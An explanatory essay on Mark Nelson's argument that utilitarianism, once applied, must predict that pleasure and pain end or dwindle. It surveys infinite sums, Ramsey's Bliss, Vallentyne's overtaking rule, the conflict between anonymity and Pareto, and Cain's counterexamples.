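# Mark Nelson's "Utilitarian Eschatology": can utilitarianism compare acts if the future never ends?

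## Why does an endless future trouble a theory that adds up happiness?

Utilitarianism is the view that we ought to bring about as much happiness as we can. In "Utilitarian Eschatology", a paper published in *American Philosophical Quarterly* in 1991, Mark T. Nelson argued that anyone who applies this view must suppose that pleasure and pain will one day stop or dwindle away. The title refers to eschatology, the branch of theology concerned with the end of the world and what follows death. Nelson's claim arises because utilitarians compare acts by adding up the good that each one does, and if the future never ends, the adding may never end either.

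"Utilitarian Eschatology" is about total act utilitarianism, which holds that an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative produces more total utility. Utility is the amount of good that an act or outcome contains, which for Nelson means pleasure minus pain. Suppose a woman has a free Saturday and can either drive her father to the sea or stay at home with a novel. The drive gives him 10 units of pleasure and gives her 3 units of pain from the traffic, for a total of 7. The novel gives her 6 units of pleasure, but her father's disappointment gives him 2 units of pain, for a total of 4. According to the theory, she ought to drive. The units are invented, and nobody has an instrument that measures them, but the theory requires only that such amounts exist and can be added together.

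Quinton (1973) pointed out in *Utilitarian Ethics* that the principle of utility makes every act either required or forbidden. It leaves a choice open only when acts tie for best. Such ties are rare and harmless when the totals are finite, but an endless future threatens to make them the normal case.

The woman cannot avoid the problem by adding up benefits only until Sunday, or until the end of the century. A theory that adds up benefits gives an obvious reason to prefer a longer pleasure to a shorter one, or a more probable one to a less probable one. But as Garcia and Nelson (1994) observe in *The Problem of Endless Joy*, it gives no such reason to prefer a pleasure merely because it comes sooner, so effects count in full however late they come. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, did count nearness in time among the things that make a pleasure worth more, but Garcia and Nelson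 regard this as a slip.

### Endless sums

Adding up happiness can still work with infinitely many people, because some endless sums have finite totals. The running total of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... goes 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, and each step closes half of the remaining gap to 1, so the sum converges to 1. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, use this sum to compare two worlds with infinitely many people. In one, the people have happiness levels of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In the other, one person has 0.9 and everybody else has 0. The totals are 1 and 0.9, so a utilitarian can say the first world is better without any new theory.

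The running total of 1 + 1 + 1 + ... eventually passes every finite number, so the sum has no finite total and is called divergent. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + ... grows twice as fast but has the same infinite total, because writing each 2 as (1 + 1) gives the first sum with brackets added.

These two sums are the same size even by the methods of Georg Cantor, the nineteenth-century mathematician who showed that some infinite collections are larger than others. Doubling an infinite number gives the same number, for the same reason that the even numbers can be paired one to one with all the whole numbers, so doubling never produces one of Cantor's larger infinities. Adding or subtracting a finite amount also changes nothing in standard arithmetic for infinite quantities, as Bostrom notes in *Infinite Ethics*, so curing one more headache leaves an infinite total unchanged.

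A sum can diverge even if its terms shrink towards zero. In 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., the third and fourth terms together exceed 1/2, as do the next four and the eight after that, so the total grows past every limit, though very slowly. Other sums have no total, finite or infinite. If good and bad years alternate for ever, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., and its running total alternates between 1 and 0. Lauwers and Vallentyne show that bracketing the terms differently gives different totals, because (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + ... gives 0, while 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + ... gives 1.

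The order in which happiness is added can also matter. Added in this order, 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 − 1/5 + ... comes to about 0.307, but Lauwers and Vallentyne rearrange the same terms so that the sum grows to infinity. Moments of time have a natural order, which gives some reason to prefer one arrangement, but people have no such order. Lauwers and Vallentyne therefore conclude that if the terms are the happiness of different people, the sum does not exist.

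### What a tie does to the theory

Suppose one act would yield 2 units of utility every day forever and another would yield 1 unit every day forever. Almost anyone would choose the first, but both totals are the same infinity. What a utilitarian should conclude from this depends on a detail of wording that hardly matters when the totals are finite.

On the definition given above, an act is permissible if no alternative produces more. Neither act produces more than the other, so both are permissible. Vallentyne (1993), in *Utilitarianism and Infinite Utility*, puts the test slightly differently, asking whether an act produces as much utility as any alternative, and gets the same result: if most acts produce an infinite amount, few fall short of the maximum and most are permissible. (Peter Vallentyne went on to argue in that paper that the theory has the means to escape.)

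If a permissible act must instead produce more than every alternative, neither act passes, so both are forbidden and the agent does wrong whichever act they choose. This wording is poor even for finite cases, since it would forbid a man to give his daughter either of two equally good gifts, and Quinton's account of ties rules it out. The first wording is also more common. Landesman (1995), reviewing Vallentyne's next paper on the subject, calls it "a standard formulation, if not the only standard formulation".

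In other cases, no total exists. The alternating years are one example. Another is an act that leads to both infinite pleasure and infinite pain, since subtracting one infinity from the other has no definite answer. The theory then has nothing to compare and gives no verdict. One could still call every act permissible, on the grounds that "no alternative produces more" is true when nothing has a total, but the acts would be permissible only because their outcomes can't be measured.

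Vallentyne (1994), in *Infinite Utility and Temporal Neutrality*, lists three outcomes that utilitarians apparently have to choose from: every act is permissible, every act is impermissible, or the theory does not determine which acts are permissible. Even the first, which sounds the mildest, is bad, because a utilitarian who accepts it has no grounds to object to an act that gives everyone half the happiness they could have had, every day, forever.

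Other forms of utilitarianism have the same problem. Some utilitarians prefer to maximise average happiness, but an average is a total divided by a number of people, and dividing one infinity by another gives no definite result. Garcia and Nelson extend the point to indirect forms of utilitarianism, which judge an act by something else, such as a rule, and to egalitarians who calculate an equal share by first adding up everyone's holdings.

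### Generations without end and lives without end

The problem arises in two possible futures. In one, every human generation has another after it, so each life is finite but there is no last person. In the other, each human being lives eternally after death, as the Western religions teach. Even one such life would contain infinite pleasure if every year of it held a little net pleasure. In both futures, the population and its pleasures can be finite at every moment, as long as time never ends.

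An endless future is not enough by itself to trouble someone who counts only the effects of each act. The woman's trip to the sea may have no effects after a few weeks, in which case its utility is finite and she can compare it with the novel as before. The problem is hard to dismiss because ordinary choices may have effects that never stop. Garcia and Nelson give the example of a couple deciding whether to have a child this year or next. The child born this year would be a different person from the child born next year, with different preferences, actions and descendants.

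The two possible children would marry different people or no one, and their own children would be different people again. If the human race never dies out, the two histories may never converge, and each option may lead to an infinite amount of pleasure, or of pain, or of both. The couple might have an excellent reason to wait, such as that the mother is ill and a child conceived now would suffer as a result. But that suffering is finite, so it makes no difference to an infinite total. On the religious picture, the couple do not even need descendants for the totals to be infinite, since either child would live for ever.

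The example relies on the effects continuing forever, which nobody can show. Garcia and Nelson say only that the effects "could well ramify endlessly". But even that possibility puts the utilitarian in an awkward position, because choices like the couple's are very common. A late train or a long telephone call can change when a child is conceived, and therefore which child is conceived.

The problem is worse for utilitarians who think we should compare whole possible worlds and choose the act that belongs to the best one. Garcia and Nelson remark that if human existence will go on forever whatever anyone does, with infinite amounts of pleasure and pain in it, these utilitarians cannot tell any of their alternatives apart. Even the trip to the sea and the novel come out equal, although their own effects end within a month.

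### Who saw the problem first

Economists faced this problem long before Nelson. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He imagined a community that "goes on for ever" and added up its enjoyment over time. He counted later enjoyments as much as earlier ones, and called discounting them "ethically indefensible". Under those assumptions, the totals for rival plans may all be infinite.

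He got round this by assuming that there is a highest rate of enjoyment an economy can reach or approach, which he called Bliss, and adding up the amounts by which each plan falls short of it. Suppose Bliss is 8 units a year. One plan yields 5, 6, 7 and then 8 for ever, and another yields 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and then 8 for ever. Both have infinite totals, but their shortfalls add up to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 for the first plan and 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 for the second. The first plan is therefore better, even though it yields less in the first year.

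The method works only where there is a ceiling and the economy gets close to it fast enough. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) describes a case, which it attributes to the economist David Gale, in which the method fails. A community must live for ever on one cake, which neither grows nor spoils. Whatever the plan, consumption falls towards nothing. If a year without cake has a value other than zero, every plan has the same infinite total, positive or negative, and the shortfalls from any ceiling also add up to infinity.

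Ramsey's paper had little influence during the Depression, when governments worried about unemployment rather than the distant future. Economists took it up again in the 1960s, and Tjalling Koopmans and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker found ways to compare endless plans without requiring each to have a finite total.

Lauwers and Vallentyne credit the philosopher Krister Segerberg with independently discovering the same problem and proposing a solution in "A Neglected Family of Aggregation Problems in Ethics", published in *Noûs* in 1976. The problem remained neglected for another fifteen years.

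It is disputed whether Quinton made this criticism three years before Segerberg, though Garcia and Nelson accept that he had sketched it. While discussing John Stuart Mill, Quinton mentions an objection that Mill does not raise: the consequences of an act "extend indefinitely into its future", so it is logically impossible to evaluate them all. Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *The Necessity of Moral Judgments*, quotes the passage and says that Nelson develops the point at length. Bennett adds that a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their consequences, who came to believe that the morally relevant future is infinite would have to give up the idea of an act's overall value and would have no more general moral view to fall back on.

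Landesman does not think Quinton's objection is about an infinite future. Quinton wrote "indefinitely", and an indefinite future need not be infinite. Landesman adds that Quinton thought the objection disappears if we call an act right when it is reasonable to expect the best consequences from it, since anyone with finite knowledge can predict only so much. That reply answers a worry about consequences too numerous to trace, but not one about infinite totals, because a person with limited knowledge can still have reason to expect that the generations will never end. Quinton's example, in which the loss of a horseshoe nail leads to the loss of a kingdom, also involves a long chain of consequences rather than an endless one. On balance, Landesman's reading seems better, although "logically impossible" is a strong phrase for Quinton to use about a merely practical difficulty.

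The philosophical debate of the 1990s began with Nelson. Vallentyne recalls in *Answers to Five Questions on Normative Ethics* (2007) that he commented on a paper of Nelson's in 1991, and that thinking about the issue led him to write several papers of his own. At first he did not know how much work economists had done, and in 1994 he thanked the philosopher John Broome for telling him that their literature existed. By then the two groups were asking rather different questions. Ramsey assumed that one should add up enjoyment and looked for a way to keep doing so when the sums had no finite total, while Nelson asked what a utilitarian has to believe about the future for the adding to work at all.

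## What exactly did Nelson conclude, and does it follow?

Vallentyne summarizes Nelson's paper as being about how to rank acts. In the bibliography to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001), he says it is about assessing actions "when the future is infinitely long". Nelson's stated conclusion goes further. In *Utilitarian Eschatology* (1991), he argued that traditional utilitarianism, once somebody applies it, implies the prediction that all experience of pleasure and pain must either end once and for all or dwindle indefinitely.

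Applied utilitarianism is utilitarianism plus the judgement that some particular act is permissible or impermissible. Garcia and Nelson repeat this definition in *The Problem of Endless Joy*. Nelson starts with a verdict the utilitarian has already reached and asks what else must be true if it is correct, whereas in Vallentyne's version of the problem the utilitarian tries to reach a verdict and fails.

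The steps below are reconstructed from Nelson's abstract, Vallentyne's summaries and the notes to Garcia and Nelson's paper, with numbering added.

1. An act is permissible if and only if no available alternative produces more total utility.
2. Some particular act is impermissible.
3. No infinite amount of utility is larger than another.
4. If pleasure and pain never end or dwindle away, every available act produces an infinite amount of utility.
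5. Therefore, pleasure and pain will end or dwindle away.

The conclusion follows from the first four steps. If it were false, then by step 4 every act would produce an infinite amount of utility. By step 3, no act would produce more than another, so by step 1 all of them would be permissible, which contradicts step 2. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject one of those four steps.

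Step 2 has to be a judgement that an act is wrong. The definition of an applied theory also covers judgements that an act is permissible, but the prediction does not follow from these, because under step 1 every act in an infinite tie is permissible. A utilitarian who only judged acts permissible could believe in an endless future without contradiction.

Step 4 is also open to doubt, because an act's effects may stop even if the future does not. If the utilitarian counts only those effects, and not everything that happens in the world, the wrongness of one lie implies only that the effects of that lie and its alternatives are not all infinite. Pleasure could still go on forever elsewhere.

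### How fast must happiness dwindle?

A community's yearly pleasure could shrink toward zero and still add up to an infinite total, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... does. If one policy led to that pattern and another gave the community twice as much pleasure each year, both totals would be infinite, so a utilitarian who relies on totals would have no reason to choose the second policy.

A total can grow very slowly and still have no upper limit. If pleasure arrives continuously at a rate of 1/x in year x, the amount accumulated since year 1 is the natural logarithm of x, which is about 7 after a thousand years, 14 after a million and 21 after a billion. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) gives this as an example of an infinite total. The utilitarian therefore needs pleasure to dwindle fast enough to keep the total finite. Halving every year does this, and so does the sequence 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and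 so on, which adds up to about 1.64.

A finite total is also possible when neither pleasure nor pain dwindles. If every day holds 5 units of pleasure and 5 of pain, each day's utility is 0 and the running total stays at 0. This works only if we subtract each day's pain from that day's pleasure before adding up the days, because adding up all the pleasure and all the pain separately leaves infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

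The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel raised a more serious objection in a letter of August 1992, which Garcia and Nelson report in a note. A utilitarian can sometimes rank two acts even though experience never ends. Sobel gave two cases:

- One act leads to more pleasure than pain at every moment forever, and the only alternative leads to more pain than pleasure at every moment forever.
- One act leads to more pleasure than pain at every moment forever, and the only alternative ends all experience on December 31 of this year.

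In the first case one total is positive and the other is negative, so the utilitarian can rank them even if both are infinite. Step 3 is therefore false unless it compares only infinities of the same sign. In the second case one total is infinite and the other is finite, which contradicts step 4, provided the endless pleasure doesn't shrink too fast. If the pleasure came to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., its total would be only 1, and a world that ended on December 31 might have a higher total.

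These cases show that applied utilitarianism does not imply Nelson's prediction. If somebody ended all experience on December 31, a utilitarian could condemn the act because experience would otherwise have been pleasant forever. Utilitarianism would then be applied to an act whose wrongness depends on the possibility of an endless future.

Nelson's argument can survive in a narrower form. A utilitarian might judge that the couple ought to wait until the mother has recovered from her illness. If both choices would lead to infinite pleasure, utilitarianism cannot support that judgement, so the utilitarian must deny that both totals are infinite. Utilitarians make judgements of this kind all the time, so the narrower argument is nearly as awkward for them as the original. But it needs an extra factual premise, that the effects of both choices would go on forever if human life did. The prediction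 that human life will end then follows from utilitarianism, the judgement and this premise together.

### Can a moral theory imply facts about the future?

Nelson thinks his result should make utilitarianism unacceptable to three groups. One group holds that claims about value never imply claims about fact. Another holds only that claims about value never imply contingent facts about the future, meaning facts that could turn out otherwise. The third expects there will always be beings who feel pleasure or pain.

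Someone might belong to the second group but not the first. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". Basl and Coons (2017) point out in *Ought to Is* that, on this principle, if we ought to reduce net suffering, then we can. That is a fact about what we are able to do, and a person might accept it but still deny that morality can imply anything about what will happen.

However, both views about value and fact are hard to maintain. David Hume held that moral conclusions never follow from purely factual premises. Bennett argues that this is false if some moral judgements are necessary. If it would be wrong in any possible circumstances to torture a baby to death for fun, then "John tortured a baby to death for fun" implies that John did something wrong. By the same reasoning, moral claims can imply facts. "John will never do anything wrong" implies that he will never torture a baby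 to death for fun, which is a contingent fact about the future.

A utilitarian verdict implies contingent facts even if the future is finite. If the woman in the earlier example ought to drive her father to the sea on Saturday, then the drive will produce more pleasure, less pain, or a better balance of the two than staying at home with the novel. Anyone who thinks morality cannot have such implications should already have rejected utilitarianism, so Nelson's argument gives them no new reason to do so.

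Nelson's prediction that all experience will end or dwindle is still unusually broad, because it covers the entire future. The claim about Saturday covers only one outing, and the woman will soon find out whether it was true. She would need Nelson's prediction for her verdicts on lying, charity and the drive, so if she began to doubt it, she would have to withdraw all three.

Bennett explains this difference by calling the finite future a "frame". A contingent moral judgement usually comes from a more general moral judgement and a fact. For example, people who think capital punishment is permissible because they believe it deters crime could give up that belief and keep their general principles. But for a consequentialist, the belief that the relevant future is finite supports the whole method of judging acts by their total consequences.

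It would still be absurd to tell an astronomer that life cannot last forever because lying is wrong. Barber (2013), in *Science's Immunity to Moral Refutation*, observes that moral convictions do not seem to count as evidence against scientific claims. He says moral anti-realists, who deny that objective moral truths exist, can easily explain this because they do not regard moral discourse as a reliable source of such truths. Basl and Coons reply that this explains too much, because people readily accept moral premises and object only to certain inferences from them.

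Basl and Coons give the example of a student who believes that it is never wrong to maximise utility and always wrong to kill an innocent child, and who concludes that killing an innocent child never maximises utility. The conclusion follows, but nobody should come to believe it by this reasoning. They argue that such a reasoner faces a dilemma. If the premises are meant to hold regardless of the facts, they imply that a contingent fact is necessary, so the reasoner should reject one of them. If the premises are not meant to hold regardless of the facts, either one of them is false or the reasoner is relying on factual assumptions that already imply the conclusion.

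A utilitarian who condemns a lie is in the second position. The verdict depends on an estimate of the lie's consequences, which already assumes that the totals can be compared, so it cannot be evidence that the world will end. Nelson does not use it that way. He argues that people who cannot believe the world will end should give up utilitarianism, which is the kind of revision that Basl and Coons recommend to the student. The implication is valid, and it gives a reason to doubt the premises.

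Nelson's case is therefore strongest against people who expect experience to continue forever, since there it needs no general thesis about facts and values. Even here, the conflict is not quite a contradiction. There could always be beings who feel pleasure or pain, but ever more faintly, and Nelson's prediction allows for that. A Christian who expects undiminished joy in heaven, or an atheist who expects each generation to be about as happy as the last, cannot avoid the conflict this way.

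Sobel's first case complicates matters for the religious believer. If an act affects only whether one person goes to heaven or hell, a utilitarian can easily rank the alternatives, because one total is positive and the other negative. Ranking them is difficult when both alternatives lead to heaven, or when an act sends some people to heaven and others to hell.

### Four escapes

Garcia and Nelson consider several ways a utilitarian might avoid the argument. One is to discount later pleasures. If each year counts 5 per cent less than the year before, 1 unit a year forever has a total of 20 and 2 units a year forever has a total of 40, so the second is better. But if pleasure grew by 6 per cent a year, the growth would more than offset the discount, and the total would again be infinite.

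Some economists argue that rationality requires discounting because, without it, it might be better at every moment to invest money than to spend it, so nobody would ever spend it. Garcia and Nelson answer that even if this were right, it would not show that discounting fits "the spirit of utilitarianism", since utilitarians count late benefits in full. A similar puzzle also arises with discounting, which weakens the economists' argument. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vallentyne describes an agent who can produce some value now or wait for the chance to produce more, and who faces the same choice at every later time. If the agent always waits, nothing ever gets produced. Vallentyne stipulates that the amounts already include any proper discount for delay.

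Ord objects that discounting changes the ranking of finite outcomes to solve a problem about infinite ones. At 5 per cent a year, sparing one person a headache today counts for more than sparing 160 people the same headache a century from now. Both harms are finite, and a utilitarian who was sure the 160 headaches were worse would have to change their mind.

A utilitarian could also avoid the problem by counting only the preferences of people now alive. There are finitely many such people, so the total satisfaction of their present preferences should be finite even if the generations never end. But people now alive may be selfish and care nothing about later generations. A utilitarian might reply that selfish preferences should not count, and appeal to the philosopher Richard Brandt's test, which excludes desires that would not survive a kind of rational psychotherapy.

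Garcia and Nelson argue that this combination is hard to justify. The filter would attribute to present people a concern for the probable interests of people not yet alive, but anyone applying the theory must ignore those interests. The proposal also changes what the utilitarian adds up. Nelson's utilitarian counts pleasure, and if someone now alive will enjoy heaven forever, that person's pleasure is still infinite. The total becomes finite only if the utilitarian instead measures how strongly people now want things.

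A more radical response is to reject step 1. Frances Howard-Snyder and Alastair Norcross proposed in 1993 that consequentialism is best understood as a theory of the good and not of the right. On this view, it ranks outcomes as better or worse but does not divide acts into permissible and impermissible. Garcia and Nelson attribute this view to "some thoughtful young consequentialist thinkers" and acknowledge that it seems to reject their first premise.

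The move avoids Nelson's argument as stated, but a small change to the argument would meet it. A theory of the good must still rank outcomes, and if it does so by comparing totals, it cannot rank two outcomes with the same infinite total. Nelson could therefore replace "this act is impermissible" with "this outcome is worse" and derive much the same prediction.

The last escape adapts Bennett's remarks about frames, though Garcia and Nelson are careful not to suggest that Bennett accepts utilitarianism. A utilitarian could treat a finite future as a condition for using the theory, and so deny that we can use the theory to learn about the future. This fits how people treat other moral verdicts. Basl and Coons note that someone who concludes "I must save Sally" does not take this as a reason to believe that they can reach her in time; they have already assumed that they can.

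This reading answers the complaint that utilitarianism derives facts from values, but the utilitarian still has to accept two suppositions that Garcia and Nelson identify as controversial: that human beings do not survive eternally after death, and that the species will become extinct. People who reject either would have reason to doubt that they could use the theory at all, so the conflict with religious belief remains.

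### Averages and equal shares

Bostrom notes that an infinite world creates the same difficulty for utilitarians who count satisfied preferences, virtue or the appreciation of beauty as well as pleasure. He says the same of prioritarian views, which add up welfare differently by giving extra weight to the welfare of the worst off.

Garcia and Nelson distinguish two kinds of theory to explain the wider problem. The economist Amartya Sen used the term "sum-ranking" for theories that rank outcomes by their totals. Average utilitarianism is not strictly sum-ranking, because it can prefer a small, happy population to a larger one with a greater total. But it calculates the average from the total, so Garcia and Nelson call it a "sum-determined" principle, which fails when there is no usable total.

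This goes too far if there is another way to define an average. If every generation has 2 units per person, the average up to any date is 2, so it is natural to call 2 the average for the whole endless future. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) suggests how an average utilitarian might use such a figure when an act affects only a finite part of an infinite world. The background average becomes a threshold, and each person counts for how far their welfare is above or below it. If the background average is 5, adding a person with welfare 7 counts as a gain of 2, and adding one with welfare 4 counts as a loss of 1.

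The suggestion requires each level of welfare to have a definite frequency in the infinite population, but that frequency can depend on the order in which people are counted. Suppose infinitely many people have welfare 1 and infinitely many have welfare 0. Counting them alternately gives an average of 1/2, but counting two people with welfare 1 for every one with welfare 0 gives 2/3. Both ways of counting are possible because neither group runs out. Birth dates supply one order, but the average utilitarian would have to explain why that order matters morally.

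Egalitarians have the same problem if they rank distributions by how far they depart from an equal share, because they need a total to calculate that share. They don't need a total if they compare people directly. If everyone in one endless future has 5 units, while in another some people have 9 and the rest have 1, a direct comparison shows that only the first is equal. But an egalitarian who compares two unequal futures by adding up the gaps between people may find that both sums are infinite.

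## Is an act better if its total stays ahead forever?

Nelson argued that utilitarians who call any act wrong must expect pleasure and pain to end or dwindle away. Vallentyne first took an interest in the problem when he commented on Nelson in 1991, and he published a response in 1993. He wrote that infinite futures "create no major problems for utilitarianism", because the theory can rank two acts even when neither has a finite total.

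Vallentyne still called an act permissible when no alternative produces more utility, but he redefined "more". One act produces more utility than another if and only if, after some time, its running total is always higher. He labelled this definition PMU*, though "the overtaking rule" is a handier name. If one act yields 2 units every day and the alternative yields 1, the first is ahead from the first day on. The second act is therefore wrong even if the future never ends, and Nelson's conclusion no longer follows.

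The better act may start with a lower total. Suppose one act yields 1 unit in each of the first four periods and 2 in every later period, while another yields 3 in each of the first four and 1 in every later period. After four periods the totals are 4 and 12. The first act then gains one unit on the second in each period, so both totals are 20 after twelve periods, and they are 22 and 21 after thirteen. The first act stays ahead from then on, so the rule ranks it higher, and would do so even if it took a million periods to overtake the second.

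If the effects of both acts stop at some point, the running totals stop changing, and the rule agrees with an ordinary comparison of totals. It can disagree when the effects go on forever but add up to something finite. An act that yields 1 unit at once and nothing afterwards has a total of 1, and so does an act that yields 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on. The running total of the second act never reaches 1, so the first act is always ahead and, read literally, the 1993 definition implies that it produces more.

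Economists already had a similar rule that avoids this result. In 1965 Atsumi and von Weizsäcker each developed what is now called the catching-up criterion. As Lauwers and Vallentyne state it, one world is at least as good as another if and only if the lower limit of its running lead is zero or more. The lower limit is roughly the lowest level that the lead keeps returning to or approaching. In that example the lead shrinks towards zero, so the two acts are equally good by this rule.

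Neither rule can rank every pair of acts. If one act yields 2, 0, 2, 0, ... and another yields 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, ..., their running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, ... and 1, 3, 3, 5, ..., and the lead switches every period. Neither act produces more than the other in Vallentyne's sense, so both are permissible.

### Reading more books or reading them faster

Someone who lives forever could read one or two books a day, and the total number of books read would be the same infinity either way. Garcia and Nelson object in *The Problem of Endless Joy* that a rule like Vallentyne's maximises the rate at which this person reads rather than the result, the number of books read. This objection is consistent with their complaint about discounting.

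Vallentyne answers in a note to *Infinite Utility and Temporal Neutrality* by numbering the books. Each day, the fast reader reads the next two unread books, while the slow reader reads only the next even-numbered one. The fast reader eventually reads every book that the slow reader does, plus all the odd-numbered ones.

This depends on which books each person reads. Landesman, reviewing *Infinite Utility and Temporal Neutrality*, imagines that the fast reader reads only odd-numbered books, while the slow reader reads every book in order. The slow reader then eventually reads everything the fast reader does, plus the even-numbered books. Vallentyne's reasoning would imply that the slow reader reads more, so the numbering cannot show that reading two books a day is better.

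Garcia and Nelson's objection is even weaker for pleasure than for books. A fast reader may only be reaching books that a slow reader will reach later. But if a woman has 2 units of pleasure every day instead of 1, her extra pleasure on Tuesday does not reduce her pleasure on Wednesday. Every day is better, and a life with 1 unit a day never catches up.

Landesman suggests that Vallentyne stop insisting on the word "more". Suppose Achilles and the tortoise run laps of a circular track forever, and at some point Achilles passes the tortoise for good. The race never ends, but we can still call Achilles the winner. Utilitarians could likewise prefer acts whose consequences stay ahead forever, without claiming that those acts produce more of anything.

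This seems to describe the rule correctly, but a utilitarian who prefers whatever stays ahead has added a new principle to the theory and must say why a person who cares about total happiness should accept it. Vallentyne answered that almost anyone inclined to defend utilitarianism would, on reflection, want 2 units at every time to count as better than 1 unit at every time. That is probably true of most utilitarians, but it supports the rule much better in this simple case than in complicated ones.

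Landesman also points out that the rule doesn't solve a related problem. Suppose a buyer will pay any sum below $1,000 for your used car, but not $1,000. Whatever you ask for, you could have asked for a little more. Similarly, if every act open to a utilitarian had a better alternative, they would have to call every act wrong, and knowing which total stays ahead wouldn't help. Vallentyne didn't set out to solve this problem, but Landesman thinks a good solution to either problem should solve both.

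### Rearranging the same happiness

Utilitarians have traditionally given everyone's happiness the same weight, wherever and whenever they live. *Sacrificing the Patrol* (Van Liedekerke and Lauwers 1997) describes this neutrality as an attraction of ranking by sums, because it brings future people into present decisions. This neutrality seems to lead to anonymity, the requirement that rearranging the same amounts of good among locations, such as people or times, leaves a world equally good. Luc Van Liedekerke objected in "Should Utilitarians Be Cautious about an Infinite Future?" (1995) that the overtaking rule violates anonymity.

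An example from Bostrom shows how. A hotel has infinitely many rooms with one guest in each, and every guest has a well-being of either 1 or 0. Compare two arrangements:

- Rooms 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, ... hold 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...
- Rooms 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, ... hold 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...

Bostrom uses the example against a later rule by Vallentyne and Kagan, but the overtaking rule gives the same result if we treat the rooms as successive days. After 300 days the totals are 200 and 100, and the first arrangement stays ahead forever.

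Yet the manager can turn the second arrangement into the first by moving guests around. The happy guests start in rooms 1, 4, 7, 10, ... and move, in that order, to rooms 1, 2, 4, 5, ... The unhappy guests start in rooms 2, 3, 5, 6, ... and move to rooms 3, 6, 9, 12, ... Every guest still has a room, and nobody has checked in or out. A utilitarian who ranks the first arrangement higher must therefore say that the hotel has improved, although nobody feels any better or worse.

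But anonymity can conflict with the strong Pareto principle, under which a world is better if some locations have more good and none has less. In the hotel, every room holds at least as much well-being in the first arrangement as in the second, and rooms 2, 5, 8 and so on hold more. If the rooms are the locations, the first arrangement is better under strong Pareto, while anonymity makes the two equal. Goodman and Lederman (2024) give a general proof along these lines in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* and credit the result to Van Liedekerke.

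Even the weak Pareto principle, which applies only when every location has more, conflicts with anonymity. Lauwers and Vallentyne discuss a line of locations with the values ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ... If each location gains one unit, every location is better off, but the list of values is the same as before, so anonymity counts the two worlds as equally good. This cannot happen with finitely many locations, because a gain at every location raises the total and a rearrangement never does. Utilitarians can therefore keep both principles in finite cases, but they must give one up if the world is infinite.

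Ng (1995), in *Infinite utility and Van Liedekerke's impossibility*, gives up part of anonymity. On Ng's view, impartiality requires indifference only to finitely many swaps, because infinitely many swaps can together make a difference even if each one alone makes none. The overtaking rule meets this requirement, since past the last swapped position the running totals are the same as they would be without the swaps.

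A sequence from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point. Start with 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and swap the second value with the third, which gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, ... From the third period on, the running total is the same as before. Next swap the third value with the fifth, then the fifth with the seventh, and so on. Each of these swaps moves the same 0 two places later without changing the long-run total. But if we make all the swaps, that 0 disappears, leaving 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., whose running total stays one unit ahead of the original's from the second period on.

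Ng explains why someone might accept finite swaps and reject infinite ones, but does not show that the order of events should matter. Goodman and Lederman doubt that indifference to finite swaps captures what Ramsey meant by impartiality, since such indifference still allows rules that depend on when people live. They propose instead that rearranging two worlds in the same way should not change their ranking. Unlike full anonymity, this requirement is consistent with the strong Pareto principle, but anyone who accepts both must leave some pairs of worlds unranked.

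The overtaking rule fails this test too. Lauwers and Vallentyne compare the sequence 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, ... with a world that has 0 everywhere. The running total is 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, ..., which is always positive, so the rule ranks the sequence above the zeros. Now rearrange it as −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, ... The running total is always negative, so the same values rank below the zeros, which look the same in any order. If each number is the value of one person's life, changing the order in which people live turns a good world into a bad one. This is harder to accept than the hotel, and Ng's point about infinite swaps does little to make it more acceptable.

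### Adding up moments or lives

Another objection is that, although we may compare running totals, we should not add up happiness moment by moment. Cain (1995), in *Infinite Utility*, imagines an infinite universe of immortal people who never move, with finitely many of them in any finite region. One act creates a sphere a foot wide that grows by a foot a year. Everyone inside it suffers forever, and everyone outside is happy until the sphere reaches them. The alternative creates the same sphere, but with happiness inside and suffering outside.

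A woman who lives a mile from the centre will enter the sphere after a little over 10,500 years. From then on, she suffers forever under the first act and is happy forever under the second. The same is true of everyone else after a longer or shorter wait, so the second act is clearly better. But at any date the sphere contains only finitely many people, and infinitely many are still outside. Up to every date, the first act has therefore produced infinitely more happiness than suffering and the second has done the reverse, so the overtaking rule ranks the first act higher.

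Vallentyne could answer that he was assuming a finite amount of utility at each time. Cain has a second case that meets this condition. A world begins with one person, its population triples at the end of every month, and everyone lives for eighty years and one month. An agent can choose one of two lives for everyone. In the first, each person is free of headaches for one month and then has a headache for eighty years. In the second, each person has a headache only for the first month. Each month is worth −1 with a headache and +1 without one, so the first life is worth 1 − 960 = −959 and the second is worth 960 − 1 = +959.

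| Month | People in their first month | Older people | Running total if the headache comes later | Running total if the headache comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 | −5 |
| 4 | 18 | 9 | 14 | −14 |
| 5 | 54 | 27 | 41 | −41 |

There are always at least twice as many people in their first month as there are older people. The running total therefore mostly reflects how lives begin, and the overtaking rule favours the world in which every life is worth −959. Most of the pain is always still to come, and as it comes, the first months of new people outweigh it. If births stopped after the fifth month, all 81 people would have headaches in the sixth, and the total would drop from 41 to −40.

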